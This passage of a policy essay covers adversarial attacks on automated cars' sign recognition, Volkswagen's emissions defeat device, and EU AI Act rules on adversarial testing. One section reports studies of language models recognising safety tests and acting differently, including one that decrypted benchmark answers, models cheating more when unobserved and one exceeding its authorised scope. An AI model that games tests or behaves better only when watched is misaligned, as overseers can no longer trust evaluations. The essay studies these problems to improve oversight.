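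Guidance for assessors could reduce this dependence. The regulation's drafters have been willing to go into detail. One annex lists animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and in May 2026 experts discussed whether automated cars should have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China is writing a national regulation based on the parallel UN technical regulation but with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It took the same approach to cyber security.

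### Between safety and security

The gap in these rules follows the way engineers divide risks among separate international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a part breaks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when low sun hides a traffic light from the camera. It includes foreseeable misuse but excludes cyber security threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyber security threats to electrical and electronic systems.

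| Why the car misreads a sign | Where the problem belongs |
|---|---|
| The camera's circuit board fails | ISO 26262 |
| Dirt or low sun makes the sign hard to read | ISO 21448 |
| Someone breaks into the car's computer and replaces the camera image | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Someone alters the sign | Unclear: the act is deliberate, but nobody has touched the car's electronics |

Each boundary makes sense on its own. Safety engineers can estimate how often a camera will face low sun, but there are no comparable statistics for an attacker, who will choose the conditions in which the car performs worst. Security engineers look for ways into a system, such as a wireless link or a diagnostic port, and a roadside sign is not one of these, even though the car's behaviour depends on it.

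The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU member states coordinate on cyber security, framed the problem in the same way when it assessed the risks of connected and automated vehicles. It says attackers can exploit each communication channel to gain "unauthorised access" to critical systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *NIS Cooperation Group*, the group also found that type approval does not cover all the cyber risks it identified, because lawmakers created the regime mainly to ensure traffic safety.

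Ordinary safety testing might still protect against deception as a side effect. A car that can read faded, muddy and half-hidden signs will probably also read signs with some stickers meant to deceive it. The extent of this protection depends on how accidental changes differ from those an attacker chooses, which a simplified model can illustrate.

Suppose the software multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight of size *w*, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is high enough. Dirt shifts each pixel up or down by *ε* at random. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the total typically changes by about *εw*√*n*. An attacker can choose the direction of each shift so that they all move the total the same way, which changes it by *εwn*. With 10,000 pixels, the attacker's change to the total is 100 times as large as the dirt's, although each pixel shifts by the same amount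 in both cases.

The factor of 100 explains how a car could pass every test in rain, mud and fog and still fail on a small pattern designed to fool it. It is not a forecast for a real car, because real recognition software is more complicated than a weighted sum and a printed sticker doesn't let an attacker control every pixel that reaches the camera.

### The AI Act's exception for vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against "adversarial examples", such as the altered stop sign.

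But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts AI in products covered by certain existing safety laws, including those on vehicle approval, from nearly all of the Act's requirements. The developer of a program that reads stop signs in a car will therefore not have to comply with Article 15, although the developer of a program that ranks job applicants will.

Article 109 of the AI Act provides an indirect route by amending Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, under which the Commission writes rules for automated vehicles. When the Commission adopts such rules for AI that serves as a safety component, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". The Commission's rules for driverless vehicles are based on the article that Article 109 amends, so the next time it revises them it could require protection against adversarial examples and a test of that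 protection. The instruction did not yet apply when the Commission last amended the driverless-vehicle rules, in March 2026.

The exception is reasonable because car makers already deal with an approval authority, and a second, overlapping set of rules and assessors would add cost and could produce conflicting demands. But the arrangement works only if the vehicle rules eventually incorporate the substance of Article 15, and "taken into account" leaves the Commission free to decide how much to incorporate. The article also addresses the Commission's own rules, whereas Regulations No. 157 and No. 185 come from UN negotiations in which the EU is one party among many.

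### Tests on production cars

None of this shows that automated cars are easy to deceive, because most research on adversarial signs has used academic models, which may differ a good deal from the software in a car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested other researchers' published attacks, as physical objects, on the sign recognition systems of commercially sold cars.

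Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system. But a success on one system usually did not carry over to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier literature had suggested. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from laboratory results that all cars were vulnerable, or from the first few failed attacks that none were.

Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to a design feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, even if the camera loses sight of it. Academic tests had typically scored each image separately and so missed the effect of this memory.

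The memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. Suppose the car captures 20 images of a sign as it approaches, and an altered stop sign goes unrecognised in 90% of them. An academic test would report a 90% success rate for the attacker, but the car needs to recognise the sign only once. If the results for each image were independent, the chance that the car missed the sign every time would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose a fake stop sign is accepted as real in only 10% of images. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Successive images resemble each other, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the memory would still make the first attack less likely to succeed and the second more likely.

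The makers probably did not add this memory as a defence, since a car needs it anyway for when lorries and trees block its view of signs. The memory is therefore an example of robustness that a maker might have without having claimed it or tested for it.

Earlier experiments had similarly mixed results. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab tested the lane recognition of a Tesla Model S. The researchers found it hard to make the car miss a lane line through inconspicuous changes to the road, and suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and covered lines. But a few small stickers on the road made the car follow a nonexistent lane towards the oncoming side. Tesla replied that a driver could take over at any time, which is a fair answer for a driver-assistance system but doesn't apply to a vehicle without a driver.

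In 2020, researchers at McAfee, a security company, altered a 35 mph sign so that the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. With cruise control on, the car began to speed up. A newer version of the camera, made by the same supplier, Mobileye, did not make the mistake. Mobileye objected that a person might also have misread the sign. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of a flaw in machine vision than the headlines suggested, although a human driver would presumably have doubted that the limit on that road was 85 mph.

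These cars had driver-assistance features, and the results don't automatically apply to the systems that Regulations No. 157 and No. 185 cover, which may have more sensors and better cross-checks. They do show that an attack's effect varies with the car model, the function and the software version, and that finding it out required driving the car past the sign, because experts could not have predicted it from a general description of the technology.

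Two carmakers could both state that altered signs will not mislead their cars. The statement is true for the first car, which has a well-designed memory and a reliable map, but false for the second, which has neither. Both cars can detect a pedestrian at the declared distance and hold an approval under Regulation No. 155, and their makers can sign the same declaration about unreasonable risk. If neither maker has reported a test with altered signs, an official can't tell from the approval files which maker's statement is true.

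### Rare attacks and monitoring after sale

A regulator might reply that this hardly matters, because people do not generally try to deceive cars. Someone who wants to cause a crash can more easily steal the stop sign, which also endangers human drivers, or drop a stone from a bridge. Authorities have limited time, and they probably save more lives by testing whether a car brakes for pedestrians than by testing how it responds to stickers.

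The rarity of attacks is a strong reason to spend less on tests of deception than on tests of braking, but it does not support a claim that the car resists deception. If attacks are rare because nobody has bothered to try them, the car's safety depends on that not changing. There are also still few driverless vehicles to attack. Failures would also be correlated, unlike in most road accidents, because cars of one model run the same software. A sign that fools one car may fool every other car of that model that passes it, and the same trick may work in other towns.

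The other half of the reply is that makers monitor their cars after sale and would notice. A maker that collected sign readings from its whole fleet could discover that dozens of cars had read 80 km/h where the map had 30. This might be the best defence against a sign that stays in place for weeks, because the maker could warn every car after the first few had passed.

The rules do not require makers to keep the data needed to identify attacks on a car's sensors. Under Regulation No. 157, the car's recorder must log events such as activation, the driver taking over, an emergency manoeuvre or a collision, with the reason, the time and the software version. It does not have to log camera images or the signs that the car has recognised. If an altered sign makes a car speed up and the driver brakes, the recorder logs this like any other intervention. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles also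 require the car's position, which would at least reveal a cluster of emergency stops at one junction.

Makers will also have to report significant safety events under Regulation No. 185, so the authority should learn of a crash at a tampered sign, but the maker may report the wrong cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal on which cyber security issues makers should report. The proposal refers to any threat to a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the small computers that run a car's functions, and aligns the reporting with Regulation No. 155. A maker that follows this wording has little reason to classify a sticker on a sign as a security incident. It would more likely report a recognition error, and its engineers would look for a software fault while the tampered sign remained in place.

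## The diesel emissions test and products that recognise a test

Before a diesel car goes on sale, a laboratory measures its exhaust against a numerical limit. This is a stricter check than vehicle cyber security approval requires. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed it for years, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx). Their software detected when a car was being tested and ran the full emission controls only then, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

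The diesel case shows that a regulator can require a test with real measurements and still learn almost nothing about how the product behaves in use. The case differs from a test of robustness because a claim about emissions involves no attacker.

### How the software recognised the test

In the laboratory, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. The American FTP-75 cycle lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 kilometres and never exceeds 91 km/h. Because the authorities publish these details, any laboratory can repeat the test and compare two cars fairly, but the manufacturer also knows exactly which half-hour of driving will be measured.

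Volkswagen had reasons to want its cars to behave differently outside the test. Some of them had a lean NOx trap, which stores nitrogen oxides for up to five minutes and then needs a richer fuel mixture to clear them. Clearing the trap uses more fuel and produces more soot. New York's complaint alleged that the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000.

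Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the software from the engine's control code and from technical documents by Bosch, which supplied the control unit. If temperatures and air pressure were within a broad range when the engine started, the software assumed that a test was under way and then looked for evidence against this. For each test cycle *i* it held a lower curve *L*ᵢ and an upper curve *U*ᵢ, and it checked whether the distance *d* that the car had covered by time *t* lay between them:

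*L*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *d*(*t*) ≤ *U*ᵢ(*t*).

Once the distance left this band, the software ruled out that cycle for the rest of the trip. After ruling out every cycle, it switched to the road settings. For example, if a cycle takes the car 5 km in the first ten minutes and the band runs from 4.5 to 5.5 km, a driver who has covered 8 km by then can't be following that cycle. Mistaking an ordinary trip for a test did Volkswagen little harm, because the car only ran clean for longer than the company wanted.

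Later versions of the software checked up to ten profiles. One band was so wide that it matched ten known test cycles, and ordinary driving could easily have stayed inside it. For the widest bands, the software therefore also checked the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn when a car is tested on rollers. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second, the software ruled out a test. Contag and colleagues found this check in four versions from December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating.

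They found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of the 924 software versions they analysed. A defeat device can be much simpler. The Fiat 500X used a timer, which works because emissions tests are short. In the early 1990s, General Motors' Cadillacs changed their fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because tests at the time were done with it off. A maker can exploit any regular difference between the test and normal use.

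### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, knew that European diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the ICCT hoped that cars built for stricter American limits would show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible. It awarded West Virginia University $69,387 to measure three of these cars.

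For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three cars, which they later identified as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. They rented the Jetta and the BMW from separate agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. None of the cars showed a fault code. The table gives their average NOx emissions as multiples of the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre.

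| Route | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 cycle | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway, 70 km | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Central Los Angeles, 26 km | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Up and down Mount Baldy, 59 km | 35 | 16 | 10 |
| Central San Diego, 21 km | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| Central San Francisco, 27 km | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The study put the Jetta's emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat's at 5 to 20 times. The team drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions averaged six times the limit over the trip, although they met the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

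The laboratory results came from the California regulator's own test facility, so the two Volkswagens were not simply defective. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel car could stay close to the limit in ordinary traffic. But the BMW also emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, so a large excess on one route did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues offered innocent explanations for the Passat's emissions, including an undersized catalyst or a setting that saved exhaust fluid so that owners refilled it less often. They also warned against generalising from three cars.

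The team presented its data in March 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, but its engineers did not admit the deception until September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that the EPA and California's regulator had by then demanded an explanation, and that the company disclosed a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests. The road tests had taken about three months, and it took more than two years after that to establish why the results differed.

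### Why the authorities missed it

The published test cycle made the fraud possible. European approval also had other weaknesses. The maker chose the car for the test, and it chose and paid the technical service. A service that asked awkward questions risked losing the work to a competitor, perhaps in another EU country.

These arrangements invite abuse, but fixing them would not have exposed Volkswagen. A scrupulous laboratory that tested a car bought at random from a dealer on the rollers would still have measured clean exhaust, because the customers' cars had the software too. The payments mattered less directly, in that they gave a technical service little reason to do more than the laboratory test the rules required.

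Checks after sale also have to differ from the original test. European authorities had no routine programme for testing cars already in use. The United States tested cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but on a dynamometer, where the software would recognise the test cycle again. Thompson and colleagues noted that no American rule required on-road testing of passenger cars.

### Road tests and checks after sale

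A European Commission working group had already considered two remedies, random speed profiles in the laboratory and measurements on the road, and the EU chose road measurements. New types of car have had to pass an on-road test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. A driver spends 90 to 120 minutes driving through a town, along country roads and on a motorway, with instruments attached to the car's exhaust. Traffic makes every trip different, so the software can't recognise the test by matching a fixed speed profile.

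The road test still has boundaries that a maker can learn. For example, it excludes roads above 1,300 metres, which would rule out the top of the Mount Baldy route, at 1,320. A maker could design a car to run clean only within the permitted conditions, although these cover far more ordinary driving than the old cycle did. At first, the EU also allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

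Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, added checks after sale. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must therefore test 50, and at least ten of these tests must cover emissions. Because a software defeat device is present in every car with that software, testing even one car can reveal it if the test differs enough from the one the maker expects.

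The authorities that do these checks must work independently of those that grant approvals, which matters because a failed check may expose a colleague's mistake. The European Commission can also test vehicles itself and fine a maker up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the rules, which could reach €3 billion for a car model that has sold 100,000.

In 2016 the Commission also proposed to stop manufacturers from paying technical services directly. The final law kept the payments and tightened supervision of the services instead. This was a missed opportunity, but independent re-testing is probably the more valuable reform, because it can expose a deception that the first laboratory could not have detected.

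Roadside measurements in European cities have found that diesel cars approved under the on-road test emit much less NOx than older ones. This is good evidence that the cars became cleaner. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the new test, since makers also faced lawsuits and public anger. It is also unclear whether the checks would catch a better-hidden device. Five years after the scandal, ICCT (2020) listed undiscovered defeat devices among the possibilities that the available American data could not rule out.

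### Can AI models recognise a test?

A language model might behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 records of models at work, including chats and coding sessions. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about where each one came from. Its score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

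The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The models were asked to tell tests from real use. They may not do this unprompted while working on a task, and Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how well they would.

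Other measurements support this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which invalidated the test.

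### Does recognition change what models do?

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts the result most like Volkswagen's. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity so that the model was less inclined to remark that it was in a test, and it became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Anthropic later withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the scenarios so often that the company did not trust the results, according to a passage Willison (2025) quotes.

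A blogger's small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can affect one version much more than another. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

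OpenAI has found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled a warning, restriction or obstacle during long agent tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the correct purpose and stating a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. For instance, a model told that the test measures persistence might continue past a warning that would otherwise stop it.

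Many models show little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests. Anthropic described the effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest, although the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors.

Outsiders can't always judge the size of the problem from developers' reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity linked recognition of the test to a specific choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

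All this makes a perfect score hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one of the company's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be much better behaved, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on test recognition.

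A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters less for jailbreak tests than for tests of how an agent behaves when there is no sign of monitoring. A red-teamer who wants help with ransomware can send the same message a criminal would send. If the model refuses because the message looks like a test, it will refuse the criminal too. Recognition matters more when testers use a standard list of harmful questions, worded as no criminal would word them. The model may then refuse those questions but answer the same requests when they are worded more naturally.

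### Deception that nobody programmed

Volkswagen's cars recognised the test because people had designed them to. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created the mechanism and Volkswagen had enabled it. An AI model may come to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it or knowing about it. Its training text includes descriptions of AI tests, and its training rewards answers that score well. Li and colleagues cite a finding that, after training aimed purely at capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being graded. The rate at which Sonnet 4.5 said it recognised a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

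Fines work differently when the deception is unintended. A car maker can avoid the fine by leaving out the defeat device, but an AI developer first has to find out whether its model has acquired one. If the law punished only deliberate deception, a developer might be safer not looking. A duty to measure the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use would avoid this problem, because a developer could breach it without intending to deceive.

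Models are also harder to inspect than engine software. Contag and colleagues wrote software to find Volkswagen's curves, and it took less than two minutes per version on average because the curves were in the code. A model contains no such list of test cycles. Researchers can train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that this separated test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. But the classifier only shows that the model represents the difference. To learn whether this representation affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the internal signal and see what changes, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

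Researchers have deliberately built the equivalent of a defeat device to check whether such methods work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an earlier model that its makers trained to add certain annotations to computer code in tests but not in real use. Since they knew what it was trained to do, they could check whether altering its internal activity made it behave in tests as it would in use. The alteration reduced the annotations. However, a harmless habit that was trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

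### Which repairs carry over

Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" test cycles for cars, or cycles that the regulator replaces from time to time. An unannounced test of an AI model would stop the developer from preparing for particular questions. It would be less effective at stopping the model from recognising the test, because a model may identify a test it has never seen from its artificial setting or tidy wording. A new cycle would have worked better against Volkswagen's software, which could recognise only the cycles in its memory.

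*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes that developers remove descriptions of tests from training data to make the tests harder for models to recognise. The equivalent in vehicle approval would be to stop publishing the test cycle. The proposal rests mainly on conceptual arguments, and experiments on it are still under way. One drawback is that outside researchers rely on published descriptions to judge whether a test is any good.

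The closest equivalent of the road test is to replay real work. A tester takes a genuine conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra, simulating more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, Li and colleagues found that conversations kept traces of the original model even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages, and a capable model might use such traces to recognise the test. Ordinary work also contains few skilled attacks, so replaying it is a weak test of a model's safeguards.

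Testing the deployed version carries over well from cars to AI models. The West Virginia team got its cars from rental agencies and a private owner, so Volkswagen could not prepare them. A regulator could open ordinary customer accounts and attack the model with its customer-facing filters in place. The developer might ban the accounts, which would be useful evidence about its safeguards. Testers would still need a separate arrangement to examine the model without its filters. They would also have to repeat the tests more often than for cars, because a developer can change the model for all its customers overnight.

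Comparing a product's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use may be the most valuable repair, because it works even if nobody knows how the product recognises a test. Thompson and colleagues did not know about the curves or the steering wheel when they found the gap between test and road emissions. Hsu and Arnesen have made an initial comparison for AI models, and OpenAI says it is beginning to track the gap directly. Anyone can measure a car's exhaust on a public road, but a model's developer holds the records of how people use it. A regulator making the comparison itself would need access to those records, with protection for users' privacy. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's own account of the gap.

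## The EU AI Act's duty to test models adversarially

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires developers to attack their own models, whereas UN Regulation No. 155 lets car makers rely on other kinds of test. The duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of new models have had to comply since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026.

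A developer can comply with Article 55 without letting any outsider attack its model, and the Act sets no minimum level of resistance to attack. A voluntary Code of Practice normally calls for outside evaluators as well. The AI Office can also test a model itself, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

### The wording of Article 55

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duty and the recitals that explain it. Developers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". A protocol for testing whether a model helps with ransomware might fix the requests, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding whether an answer is harmful. This would make results comparable, but developers would know the test in advance, as carmakers do with the published driving cycle.

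The Act doesn't name any protocol, and the Code lets developers choose their method. The EU could later adopt a harmonised standard, and a developer that followed it would be legally presumed to have met the duties it covered. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission explained before August 2026 how developers were complying, and it mentioned the Code but no such standard. There are plenty of public benchmarks, but there does not seem to be an officially agreed protocol yet for attacking a model's safeguards.

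The protocols and tools must also reflect "the state of the art". This is in tension with using an agreed protocol, because attackers have usually changed their methods by the time everyone agrees on one. The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, ahead of the "best practice" that developers generally accept. A developer that tried only last year's jailbreaks would therefore not meet the requirement, even if all its competitors did the same.

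The evaluation has to include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", so a developer must both run tests and keep records of them. But the Act does not specify how long the attack should last or how skilled the attackers should be. An employee who spends an afternoon typing trick questions is doing adversarial testing in the ordinary sense, and only the Act's reference to the state of the art makes this inadequate.

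The testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which are risks specific to the most capable models that could cause serious harm on a large scale. A jailbreak that makes a model write insults would not normally count. Suppose a developer's red team finds 12 jailbreaks that yield real help with cyber attacks, and the developer blocks 10, records the other 2 and releases the model. The developer has conducted and documented adversarial testing, but whether it has done enough about the remaining 2 depends on Article 55(1)(b), a separate duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which also has no pass mark.

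Under Recital 114, developers should evaluate a model "in particular" before they first release it, and the testing may be internal or independent. A developer can therefore comply by using only its own staff, even if no outsider has tested its robustness claim.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary and its safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Those that don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. A signatory that ignores part of the Code breaks the law only if it also breaches the Act, but it would have to explain how else it complied.

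The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers adversarial testing, and Meta declined to sign the Code. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to adjust the threshold so that the duties would still apply only to the most advanced models.

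### What the tests have to cover

Before releasing a model, a signatory must evaluate it for four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists red-teaming only as one possible method, alongside question sets, simulations and experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. But some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

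Evaluators can remove a model's safeguards and measure how much harm it could do. To test a claim that the safeguards are robust, they have to leave them on and try to get past them. The two results can differ, because a model able to design a pathogen may reliably refuse to, and a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass may not be capable enough to be dangerous.

The Code requires both kinds of evaluation. When measuring capabilities, testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. Appendix 3.3 also requires tests of whether the safeguards work "under adversarial pressure". It mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which the attacker trains the model further so that it stops refusing. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and whether the safeguards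 are likely to weaken.

How thoroughly a developer tests these safeguards depends on how much it relies on them. This is sensible, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens matters little if the model knows no more than a textbook. But a developer that underestimates its model's knowledge of biology will conclude that the filter is unimportant and test it too lightly.

Measure 5.1 of the Code comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases the model. The developer decides what is sufficient. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin and judges whether the risk meets the criteria. If it doesn't, the developer must improve the safeguards and assess the risk again, or keep the model off the market.

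The drafters did specify an attacker precisely when they addressed the theft of a model's parameters. They defined outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. There is no such definition for jailbreaking. If a developer reported that its safeguards had withstood a team of that size with that budget, readers would have a fair idea of what the claim meant, and a much better one than "sufficiently robust" gives them.

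### Time, access and staff

The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. This is much longer than the two days Italy sets aside for repeating tests on a vehicle, although the 20 days include designing the tests and analysing the results. It is similar to the few weeks that auditors typically get at the lowest of the four audit levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues.

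Under the Code, testers receive, where appropriate, the model's internal activity, its reasoning before it answers, relevant training data and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must also have enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can fix software bugs. The Code warns that bugs and refusals may make a model look less capable than it is.

A test team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. As evidence of expertise, the Code accepts a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed an established evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. These qualifications are closer to the task than those Italy requires of its vehicle assessors, but a virologist and a statistician could together meet them even if neither had ever broken a safeguard.

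### When outsiders must test the model

The final Code also requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" assess the model before release, with two exceptions. The first draft had suggested the AI Office as one of these evaluators, according to the technology news site The Decoder, but the final text doesn't give it this role.

A developer may test a model without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work. But the developer judges whether applicants are qualified, so it could end up with nobody to appoint if it applies the criteria strictly.

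The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer must expect that the new model could not cause harm in any materially different way, find at most minor increases in its scores on capability tests, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Developers therefore don't have to repeat expensive tests after every small update.

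The exception works better for capabilities than for safeguards. Suppose a developer retrains a model to refuse fewer harmless medical questions and accidentally makes it easier to jailbreak. The new version scores the same as the old one in biology, and the developer knows of no new weakness because nobody has looked hard enough. The developer could then skip the outside evaluation that might have revealed the problem, though its own staff would still have to test the safeguards.

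Small increases in capability may also add up over several models. The earlier model used for comparison must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, but the definition does not clearly require outsiders to have tested it. A developer might compare its second model with its first and its third with its second, finding only a minor increase each time. Under the Code, developers should allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but it would be safer to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had tested.

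Even when outsiders evaluate the model, they may not attack the safeguards. The Code requires them to conduct evaluations under the appendix that includes safeguard tests, which suggests that they should run those tests too. But a developer might argue that outsiders can measure the model's knowledge of pathogens while the developer's own staff try the jailbreaks. The file would then contain a report by independent evaluators, but only the developer's own tests would support the robustness claim. Anyone reading such a file should check whether the outsiders tested the safeguards.

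The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. On paper this is stricter than vehicle approval, where makers pay the technical services, but it is hard to apply when an evaluation company earns a third of its income from one developer. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested clarifications, particularly on financial and management independence, and the Office's views may still change.

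The AI Office is also considering embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. It asks how long evaluators should stay, what they may publish and how to settle disputes about the scope of their work. Embedded evaluators could see how a developer chooses and interprets its tests, which an evaluator given only an account for 20 days would probably miss.

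Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not take legal action against evaluators who follow certain rules, or normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They also may not train the model on the evaluators' attacks without permission. Such training would make it easy to pass the same test next time. These protections are valuable because they let an evaluator publish a jailbreak even if the developer objects, but the developer still chooses who gets this access.

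### The report to the AI Office

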